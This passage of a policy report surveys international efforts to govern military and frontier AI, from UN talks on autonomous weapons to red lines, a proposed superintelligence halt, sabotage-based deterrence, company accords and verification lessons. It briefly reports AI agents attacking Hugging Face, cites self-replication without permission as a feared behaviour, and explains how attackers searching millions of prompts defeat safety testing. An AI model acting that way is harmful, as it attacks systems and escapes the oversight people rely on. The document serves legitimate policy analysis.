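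| AI list approved in seconds | Does not cover it | Does not cover it | Requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify each target |

The target list has the most human involvement on paper but arguably the least human control. It still falls outside the proposed treaties because a person intervenes before the attack. Existing law handles this case better than its critics usually acknowledge. A rule that covered only autonomous weapons would also give armies a reason to add a hurried approval step to a weapon and stop calling it autonomous.

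### Prediction and explanation in the definitions

Much of engineers' contribution to this debate concerns whether anyone can predict how an autonomous weapon will behave. A network that recognises vehicles may do very well on its test pictures but much worse in snow, in smoke or in a country whose trucks were not in its training data. Its developers can't predict these failures by reading the code, so they have to test the network, and the results hold only for conditions like those in the test.

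The December 2025 draft dealt with this only indirectly, through its clauses on anticipating a weapon's effects. The ICRC reported that by July 2026 the draft had new requirements for the weapons' operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". A predictable weapon behaves as its users expect in given conditions, and a reliable one does so nearly every time. Traceability means that investigators can reconstruct what happened, and explainability means that someone can give the reasons for a particular choice of target. Predictability and reliability matter most for missile defence, where nobody has time to read an explanation, while explainability matters most to someone reviewing a target list.

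Most of this did not last. American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text in the final 15 hours of the September talks and removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026). *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) reports that they also removed a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026) adds that they removed ethical considerations. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

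All three articles repeat one Washington Post investigation, which relied on documents and three anonymous sources. But other evidence supports it. Austria's delegate complained publicly that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and Human Rights Watch (2026) named Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. Tan notes that the Pentagon's 2023 directive contained provisions similar to some of the deleted ones, though President Trump had ordered a revision of it in June.

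A lawyer could have had a defensible reason to remove "explainable". Engineers have no agreed test for it, and methods for explaining a neural network's output can produce convincing but wrong explanations. That justification is weaker for "reliable", because armies have measured the reliability of weapons for decades.

The September report still required that users be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. France's delegate said the report lacked, among other things, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission, legal reviews of modified weapons and the technical details of testing.

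### From expert meetings to the 2026 mandate

Digital Watch recounts that CCW members agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons and later handed the subject to the GGE. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles. At the December 2021 review conference, Switzerland (2021) spoke for 16 states that were deeply disappointed with the group's progress. A new mandate in 2023 gave the GGE three years to agree on the elements of a possible instrument, and 30 days of formal meetings produced the September 2026 report.

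Support for a treaty has grown, but people count it in different ways. The figures below come from Reaching Critical Will (2025); Human Rights Watch; Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*; and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The campaign's exact criterion comes from Jurist, a legal news service.

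| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Moving towards negotiations on the basis of the draft |
| September 2026 | 76 | Moving to negotiations |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 | A General Assembly committee resolution asking the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |
| November 2026 | 98 | Negotiating a binding instrument, or being open to it |

The 163 votes for the resolution are the largest figure, but they show the least commitment because "an instrument" need not be binding. Only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained. The 98 states are a better measure of support for a treaty, though some of them are only open to one. Of the 76 states in September, 70 belonged to the CCW. They are a 55% majority of its members, but the CCW does not make decisions by vote.

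The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran over into the next morning. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year, as Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee responsible, had offered a compromise on 23 October, with a draft protocol by 2028 and 15 days of negotiations in each of two years. Løvold followed what became of it:

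- By Thursday evening, delegations had put square brackets, which mark disputed words, around all the operative parts.
- On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law.
- During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one without the presumption.
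- At about two in the morning the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The final decision gives the GGE a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus. Jurist reports that the group will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and that states will decide only after the drafting. During the conference, the United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

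The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome "a significant step forward" and described the mandate as one to begin drafting an instrument that regulates the use of these weapons (statement reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are accurate. The group must now produce an instrument for the first time, rather than only its elements, but that instrument could be a set of guidelines.

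### How the consensus rule shapes the text

Consensus lets any one state remove what it dislikes, and it gives the most power to the state that minds failure least. In November, the majority wanted a result badly enough to keep conceding through the night. Russia could accept having no result, so it had little reason to concede anything. A majority weakens its position further when it announces in advance how much it needs an agreement.

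The rule also makes late objections more effective. If a delegation reopens a settled paragraph on the last day, the others must either accept the change or risk losing three years of work. A team of ten lawyers can reopen many paragraphs at once. Before the final session, Belgium's delegate warned against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). Vague wording stays in the text because each government can interpret it in its own way.

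Still, any text the group agrees on has the consent of the states that matter most for these weapons. The American delegate praised the agreed definition, saying that one had "long eluded" the group, an endorsement that an assembly could not have obtained by outvoting the United States. The US government would now find it awkward to claim that nobody knows what an autonomous weapon is.

### Leaving the CCW

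Løvold argues that states that want strong rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. The landmine campaign did this to win the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty's members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. States took the Arms Trade Treaty to the General Assembly after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a consensus conference in March 2013. The Assembly adopted the same text within a week, by 154 votes to 3.

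The Mine Ban Treaty also shows the weakness of a treaty without the main military powers. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave it because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Autonomous weapons would probably put more strain on a treaty than mines did. Armies had used mines for decades and knew what they would lose by giving them up, whereas many now see autonomy as a future advantage. A state that gave up autonomous drones while its neighbour kept them would also need a way to check what those drones could do.

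Several governments want to keep the talks in their current forum. South Korea and Japan stressed the value of having the major military states taking part. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the talks, so not all of the 98 states that support or are open to a treaty want to move them.

On the other hand, no treaty that includes the great powers is on offer. The CCW talks could produce a text in 2028, but its strength is unknown, and either the United States or Russia can still block it. A separate treaty could ban weapons that target people, restrict its members' exports of these weapons and their parts, and make the weapons harder for other governments to defend in public. But it would have little effect on a war between states that had refused to join.

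The treaty's supporters would probably do best to use the two years in Geneva while drafting a text that they could take to the General Assembly if the CCW fails. Preparing it would also help them in Geneva, because a credible plan to leave is one of the few things the majority can bargain with. Russia and the United States evidently prefer the CCW, where they have a veto. Russia's delegate called discussion in any other forum counterproductive, and the American delegate asked states to give priority to the CCW.

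## Competing rules for the most capable AI

Diplomats working on autonomous weapons have a forum and a draft, but governments have not begun to negotiate a treaty limiting frontier AI. People who want such limits disagree about what to restrict. Some want to forbid particular uses and behaviours, and others want to stop anyone from building superintelligence. A third proposal relies on the threat of sabotage, a fourth on promises by companies, and a fifth on new international bodies.

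### Red lines

A red line is a specific use or behaviour of AI that all parties agree to forbid. In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, asked governments to agree on such lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it. Signing does not commit them to any particular line, but the organisers give examples of uses that could be forbidden, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, and of behaviours, such as a system copying or significantly improving itself without explicit human permission.

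The proposal works only if rival governments want to avoid the same disasters, the lines are clear enough to test, and developers can show that their systems will not cross them.

There is some evidence of a shared wish, such as the promise by Presidents Biden and Xi to keep nuclear decisions in human hands. The campaign's workshops in five countries repeatedly identified the same six dangers, though people who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour them already. The campaign also counts US Vice President JD Vance among the leaders who support binding international guardrails. However, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that in a September 2026 speech Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, which is hard to reconcile with the campaign's claim.

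The suggested lines are hard to word clearly. One would forbid the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was one of the year's most alarming incidents, but it might not have crossed this line, because OpenAI had not released the agents and a website for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. The ban on self-improvement has a similar gap, because a company can give its AI permission to do almost any research.

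An essay on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, suggests starting with clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. It says that developers of today's large language models probably cannot show that their systems will stay within a given red line.

Ordinary testing doesn't solve this, because some people search for prompts that get around a safeguard. Suppose a model gives dangerous help to one random prompt in a million. A test of 3,000 prompts would find nothing 99.7% of the time, but an attacker whose program tried ten million could expect about ten successes.

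The essay replies that the burden of proof should fall on the developer, as it does on the operator of a nuclear plant, who has to prove that a serious failure is extremely unlikely before starting the reactor. That is a fair demand when the danger is a biological weapon. But if no developer can meet it, a strict version of the red lines would take today's leading models off the market, and a loose version would resemble the thresholds that companies already set for themselves. The Global Call leaves the choice between the two to later negotiations.

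Those negotiations have not started. Governments had reached no agreement by early December 2026, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) describes President Trump as unwilling to join one.

### A halt to building superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

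The statement doesn't define superintelligence precisely enough for an inspector to use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, tried to supply the missing rules in a draft agreement that November. The draft would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimated figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need monitoring. Anyone whose chips in one place had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to register them and accept supervision.

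Supporters of a halt believe that nobody could control a superintelligence built with present methods, and that one might arrive too soon for governments to wait for proof. They also assume that building one takes so many specialised chips that governments could find and count them.

Critics asked how scientists could agree that superintelligence is safe if nobody is allowed to build it. Supporters can answer that researchers can study control methods on weaker systems, and that regulators expect evidence that a new reactor is safe before it runs. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures and said it wasn't a ban in the usual sense.

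A more practical weakness of the limit on computation is that better training methods reduce the computation a model needs. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold every two years. Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips, which make no difference to a limit on operations, but the rest comes from better methods. If better methods alone halved the necessary computation each year, a model that needs 100 times the limit today would fit under it in less than seven years.

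For this reason MIRI's draft would also restrict research into more efficient training. Governments would find such research much harder to police than chips, since a good idea for an algorithm can fit on a sheet of paper. The restrictions would also make the ordinary work of many computer scientists illegal.

A prohibition also faces political obstacles. Trump rejected calls to slow down and wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. It also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agree with Dario Amodei's call to pace development. But slowing development is a much weaker measure than prohibiting it, and Amodei opposes even a pause.

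### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They called their central idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals, which it could dominate if it kept control of the AI and endanger if it lost control.
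2. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop it.
3. They also have the means. Hackers can spoil a training run or damage a data centre's power supply, and missiles can destroy the building.
4. A state that expects this has little to gain from a dash for dominance.

Under MAIM, governments would say in advance which acts would provoke which response, so that a dispute escalates in known steps instead of jumping to war. They would also build data centres away from cities. MAIM sets no limit on any particular model.

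Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, whereas a state practising MAIM would have to strike before the harm occurred. MAIM depends on the kind of arrangement that the strategists behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty feared, in which whoever moves first is rewarded.

A state would also struggle to know when to strike. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but they can't detect someone in an ordinary building finding a better algorithm, which could suddenly put an AI project ahead. A saboteur would also have to succeed repeatedly, because a company with backup copies can restart a spoiled training run.

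Defenders of MAIM reply that deterrence never needed perfect clarity. American and Soviet leaders were often vague about what would make them use nuclear weapons, and a fair chance of losing a project worth billions may be enough to discourage it. Defenders also present MAIM partly as a description of the current situation, since the great powers can already attack each other's data centres. They are probably right about this capability, but it deters only if the rival knows what would trigger an attack. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, any extra hostility caused by sabotage would also make the leading team less careful.

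### Promises by companies

Technology companies have made joint promises about AI safety since July 2023, when seven American firms agreed with the White House to test their models before release. At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading companies promised to set thresholds above which a risk would be "intolerable" unless they reduced it. OpenAI's rules, quoted by the organisers of the Global Call, require it to "halt further development" of a model with critical cyberattack abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. Governments have become more comfortable with voluntary commitments. MeriTalk contrasts the Bletchley summit, which focused on safety, with the New Delhi summit of February 2026, whose declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures".

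The most recent set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that Trump signed an order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so the accord deals with frontier models in general, despite its title.

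*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and then an external auditor should do the same. An independent committee of the company's directors should receive all the resulting reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

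The accord set no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed to some. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is weaker. The companies "will aim to" have it meet by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

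The case for such promises is that companies understand their systems better than officials do, can change their rules faster than a legislature, and have reputations to lose. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

Competition could lead companies to abandon a promise. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 rules that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A promise made by six rivals together is more likely to last than one made alone, because each can expect the others to bear a similar burden. But no Chinese developer signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon.

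Outsiders will also find it hard to know which companies have kept their commitments, because each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's directors. The government's separate scheme for reviewing frontier models before release is even less transparent. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the scheme's terms, which the administration had kept confidential.

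The accord's supporters disagree about what comes next. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. The text allows that laws may eventually follow. If they do, legislators will know from the first year of audits which checks are feasible, which is an advantage over starting with an untested law.

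### New international bodies

Ho and colleagues sorted the ideas for new institutions into four types. Three of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and two had ties to OpenAI, both companies that such an institution would supervise.

| Body | What it would do | Precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what scientists agree on about risks and benefits | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little settled science, and political pressure |
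| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | The nuclear and civil aviation agencies | AI changes quickly, and states may not join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Useful AI can also be dangerous |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers and computing power together for safety work | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Access to companies' models, and loss of their safety staff |

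Other scholars have gone further and proposed a joint laboratory that would be the only place allowed to build the most advanced systems. This would end the race if every capable state took part. It would also concentrate enormous power in a single institution, and every state would have to trust whoever ran it.

All these bodies assume that the risks cross borders and that the leading AI powers will join. The second assumption is in doubt. At the New Delhi summit, the American delegation's message included "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

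One possible answer is to start without the reluctant powers and make membership valuable. Robert Trager, a co-author of the Ho paper, and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body should certify countries instead of individual models. Members would refuse to buy AI products from an uncertified country or to sell it chips and other inputs. Civil aviation works similarly. If a country's safety oversight falls short, its airlines may be unable to expand abroad. But a boycott hurts only if the members have something the outsider needs, and few countries would stop using American AI.

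In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The plan put development and wider access first, which gives governments that can't afford their own frontier models good reason to like it and makes it closer to the Frontier AI Collaborative than to an inspection agency.

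Sceptics say Beijing could write rules and win friends without accepting any limit on its own companies. They may be right, but an organisation can both help its members and limit what they do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps its members with civilian nuclear power and also inspects them, and the help gave many states a reason to accept the inspectors. Sharing a technology that has both civilian and military uses can also be dangerous. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research.

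### A suspected secret training run

Suppose two rival states have agreed that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. One of them notices that a data centre in the other is using far more electricity than the company that owns it declared. A former engineer says the company is training a model past the limit, which the company denies.

| Proposal | What the suspicious state should do | Where it gets stuck |
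|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Ask the rival's regulator, or an international technical body, to make the company prove its model is safe | A large training run crosses no line about behaviour, and there may be no finished model to test |
| Halt, in MIRI's draft | Demand an inspection and, if the run is real and continues, take "protective actions" up to destroying the equipment | The last step could start a war |
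| MAIM | Spy for confirmation, warn the rival, spoil the training run and, if that fails, attack the data centre | The rival may retaliate, or rebuild in secret |
| White House Accord | Nothing. The company's auditor should tell its directors. | A foreign government has no role |
| Inspection agency | Report its suspicion and ask for inspectors | The agency can't punish anyone |
| Joint laboratory | Treat any large run elsewhere as a breach | Every power must already have given up its own projects |
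| China's organisation | Raise the matter with other members | The proposal included no inspectors |

The state has little time, because the data centre will reach the limit in 29 days if it has 100,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. By contrast, the UN Security Council took more than four years to impose its first sanctions on Iran after outsiders exposed the country's secret nuclear sites in 2002.

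MAIM is fast enough, but it encourages a government to act on weak evidence. The more harm the government expects from a forbidden model, the less evidence it needs before striking. Suppose it thinks the model would harm it ten times as much as the conflict that a successful strike would cause. On average, it gains by striking whenever it thinks the chance that the model exists is above 10%. If it struck at that level of suspicion, nine in ten strikes would hit a company that had kept to the limit.

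The final step in MIRI's draft, as in MAIM, is an attack on a data centre, but the draft adds an inspection first, which gives an honest company a chance to clear itself. This is a large improvement if inspectors can arrive within days and know what to look for. A joint laboratory also makes the decision easier, because the state would only have to show that a large training run was taking place, not estimate its exact size.

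The red-lines approach could cover the case if the parties made the computation limit a red line, though the Global Call's own examples concern uses and behaviours. The United States and China could raise the question with each other through the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026, but the agreement doesn't oblige either to answer.

### How older agreements dealt with cheating

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five security arrangements for lessons about AI: the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use technology.

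Their main lesson is that an agreement needs strong verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and defectors exposed the secret Soviet programme. An opposition group revealed Iran's nuclear programme, and IAEA inspectors confirmed the violation afterwards. In both cases the first warning came from people with inside knowledge, so an AI agreement ought to protect someone like the engineer in the example.

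Inspectors can find a violation without being able to stop it. The IAEA reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions. If an AI agency worked the same way, a case against an American or Chinese company would go to a council where the company's own government has a veto. The agency could therefore enforce its rules against a small country much more easily than against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China.

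Agreements also fail when a country leaves. The United States withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Russia halted inspections under New START, the last of the START treaties, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. The United States and Russia both said they would respect the treaty's limits on warheads, but without inspections neither could easily confirm that the other was doing so.

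Wasil and colleagues draw other design lessons from existing international agreements. The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology, which gives the strongest states a reason to stay while others keep a majority. The United States once rejected a plan to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because inspectors might learn commercial secrets, and AI companies would raise the same objection about their models' weights. The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, and critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the arrangement's control lists. A limit on computation would need frequent updates as training methods improved, so it would be wise to let a technical committee lower the limit without every member's approval.

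Five cases are too few to prove that verification makes an agreement work. Syria used chemical weapons even though the OPCW has inspectors. States may also accept inspectors most readily for the weapons they care least about, so low military value could explain both the inspections and the compliance. That would be discouraging for AI, which governments value highly. But according to the same study, countries are likely to accept more openness as they see greater danger.

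### Where scientists stand

Many of the scientists involved support more than one proposal. Hinton and Bengio signed both the Global Call and the superintelligence statement, and Bengio also co-wrote the Ho paper on international bodies. Hendrycks, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, signed the Global Call too. These positions are compatible if a scientist regards red lines as the first step and the other proposals as ways to enforce or extend them.

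The Global Call has the widest support across the US–Chinese divide. Its signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton; the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University; and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai. Its support is broad partly because it would require little of them. OpenAI can support red lines in principle and keep training larger models, which it could not do under a halt.

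Yann LeCun, who dismisses fears of human extinction from AI, has also argued that strict rules on research would strengthen a few large companies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and that governments should strengthen defences against its misuse. On their view, the training run in the hard case is not an emergency in itself, and attacking it would be reckless.

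Other researchers object to the choice of harms. After an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that talk of hypothetical future minds drew attention away from how companies were already exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for their products' output.

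The red-lines campaign has tried to bridge this gap. Its examples of red lines include mass surveillance, sexual images of children and systems that pass themselves off as human. Kate Crawford, a scholar known for work on AI's use of labour and natural resources, signed the call. A halt to superintelligence or a threat of sabotage offers less to people with these concerns, since neither would change how a company treats the workers who label its data.

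In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about extinction make people less concerned about AI's present harms. The experiments involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about catastrophic risks became more worried about those risks but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and present harms remained their greater concern. The experiments measured only public opinion, and only over a short time. Legislators may still have to choose between addressing catastrophic risks and present harms, because they have limited time to pass laws.

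## Open letters, boycotts and refusals to work

Scientists who want a new rule for AI can warn the public, as the signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines did. An open letter works if it makes voters and officials worry about something they had ignored. Scientists can also refuse to take part in a project, which requires no persuasion but stops the project only if its managers can't find other people with the same skills. Employees can also bargain by threatening to protest or leave unless their company changes its policy. If they win, the new policy may bind the company's customers too. These acts often overlap. When thousands of employees sign a letter, they warn the public and also let management know that some of them may resign.

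### The argument of the 2015 letter

The best-known warning about military AI is the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which has collected more than 34,000 signatures. The signatories wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", for these reasons:

1. Weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves will be feasible within years, not decades.
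2. If any major military power pushes ahead with them, a global arms race is virtually inevitable.
3. They need no costly or rare materials, so every significant military power will be able to mass-produce them cheaply.
4. They will then reach the black market, where terrorists, dictators and warlords can get them for assassinations or ethnic killing.
5. Such a race would not benefit humanity, and a ban should prevent it.

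AI researchers have special authority only on the first point. The others concern governments, factories and arms dealers, where knowing how to train a neural network is little help. Critics of such campaigns object that expertise in AI is not expertise in war, and they are right about most of this argument. But anyone can now check the forecast against what happened.

The signatories expected autonomous weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and they were right about the price. A small attack drone costs about $500, roughly as much as a rifle, and Ukraine's government says the country made more than two million drones in 2024. Mexican drug cartels drop explosives from similar drones. But people fly most of these drones by remote control, and the letter's definition of autonomous weapons excludes them. UN investigators reported in 2021 that a Turkish-made drone able to attack without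 a link to its operator had been used in Libya, but they did not establish that it had killed anyone on its own. The signatories most feared autonomous weapons that pick out members of an ethnic group, and no such use has been well documented so far.

The signatories also missed one of the main ways a large army would use AI. The US military confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in its conflict with Iran and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If humans do make the final decisions, the ban proposed in 2015 would not cover these tools.

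The third reason also makes the ban harder to enforce, because if anyone can build a weapon from cheap parts, inspectors can't control the materials as they control uranium. The letter's closest precedent is the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted under the CCW in 1995, before any army had used such weapons widely. But many more armies want autonomous drones than badly wanted blinding lasers.

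### What the letters changed at the UN

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who helped organise the 2015 letter, wanted it to "help move the UN talks along", according to Communications of the ACM. The CCW had already held two of its informal expert meetings by then, and in December 2016 its members handed the subject to the GGE. The letter probably helped by showing that concern went beyond campaigners, but campaign groups and several governments were pressing for the same step, so nobody can say how much the scientists contributed.

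The second letter, in August 2017, came from 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries, IEEE Spectrum reported. The founders began by welcoming the GGE, so their letter can't have led to the group's creation. They offered technical advice and asked governments to prevent an arms race. They had timed the letter for the group's first meeting, but the UN had cancelled the meeting because a few states had not paid their dues, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. The group met that November instead.

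Fortune (2017) noted that the letter was more cautious than the accompanying press release, which called for "a ban on their use internationally". The organisers' headline also described the letter as a demand for a ban. News coverage may therefore have presented a founder who wanted only strict oversight as a supporter of a ban.

Neither letter changed the consensus rule or gave a military power a reason to do without these weapons. The GGE began work after experts had publicly stated their views, and nine years later it has still not produced a treaty.

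### Warnings about frontier AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975, and published 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. One was that states should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, and another was that AI developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI both signed, but their companies were soon racing each other. Unlike the biologists' precautions, the AI principles had no funder or government to enforce them.

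In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called in an open letter for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Almost 32,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk signed about two weeks after registering his own AI company, xAI, which shows that signing can commit a person to very little.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, which was easy because it required no action from them. It still reached governments, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in a speech to the European Parliament that September. Britain announced the Bletchley summit about a week after the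 statement appeared, although the prime minister had already met the heads of the same three companies. The red-lines call and the superintelligence statement of 2025 again made demands.

### Two protests in 2018

In February 2018 the Korean research university KAIST opened an AI centre with Hanwha Systems, an arms manufacturer. In April, Walsh and more than 50 other researchers from about 30 countries announced that they would boycott the university. They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

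The scientists boycotting KAIST had leverage because a university depends on its reputation and on foreign colleagues. The president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied that KAIST had no intention of building autonomous weapons and gave the promise they wanted, and Walsh called off the boycott within days. The centre stayed open. If Shin was telling the truth, KAIST didn't have to change its plans to keep the promise, and no outsider had a right to check whether it did keep it. The boycott shows that scientists can get a public commitment quickly, but there is no evidence that it changed any research.

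About 3,000 Google employees asked for more that spring. They wanted the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and to promise never to build "warfare technology". They made up about 3.5% of the staff of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and about a dozen people resigned. Belfield stressed that the employees' skills were scarce. The contract was also reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, so Google could afford to give it up.

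In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. It then published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The employees had obtained a company rule, but it was narrower than they wanted because Google still intended to work with the military in other areas.

The protests at Google did not stop Project Maven. Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026), and by 2024 American forces were using Maven's software to help find targets in the Middle East. Critics who object that a refusal only passes the work to someone else are therefore right about this project, but Google's pledge not to build AI weapons also kept one of the world's strongest AI companies from openly making them for nearly seven years.

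Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. In the announcement, its executives cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. Management had adopted the pledge under pressure from employees but could withdraw it without asking them.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In the next dispute, a company's management objected to some government uses of its AI. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*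 (2026) treats these facts as undisputed.

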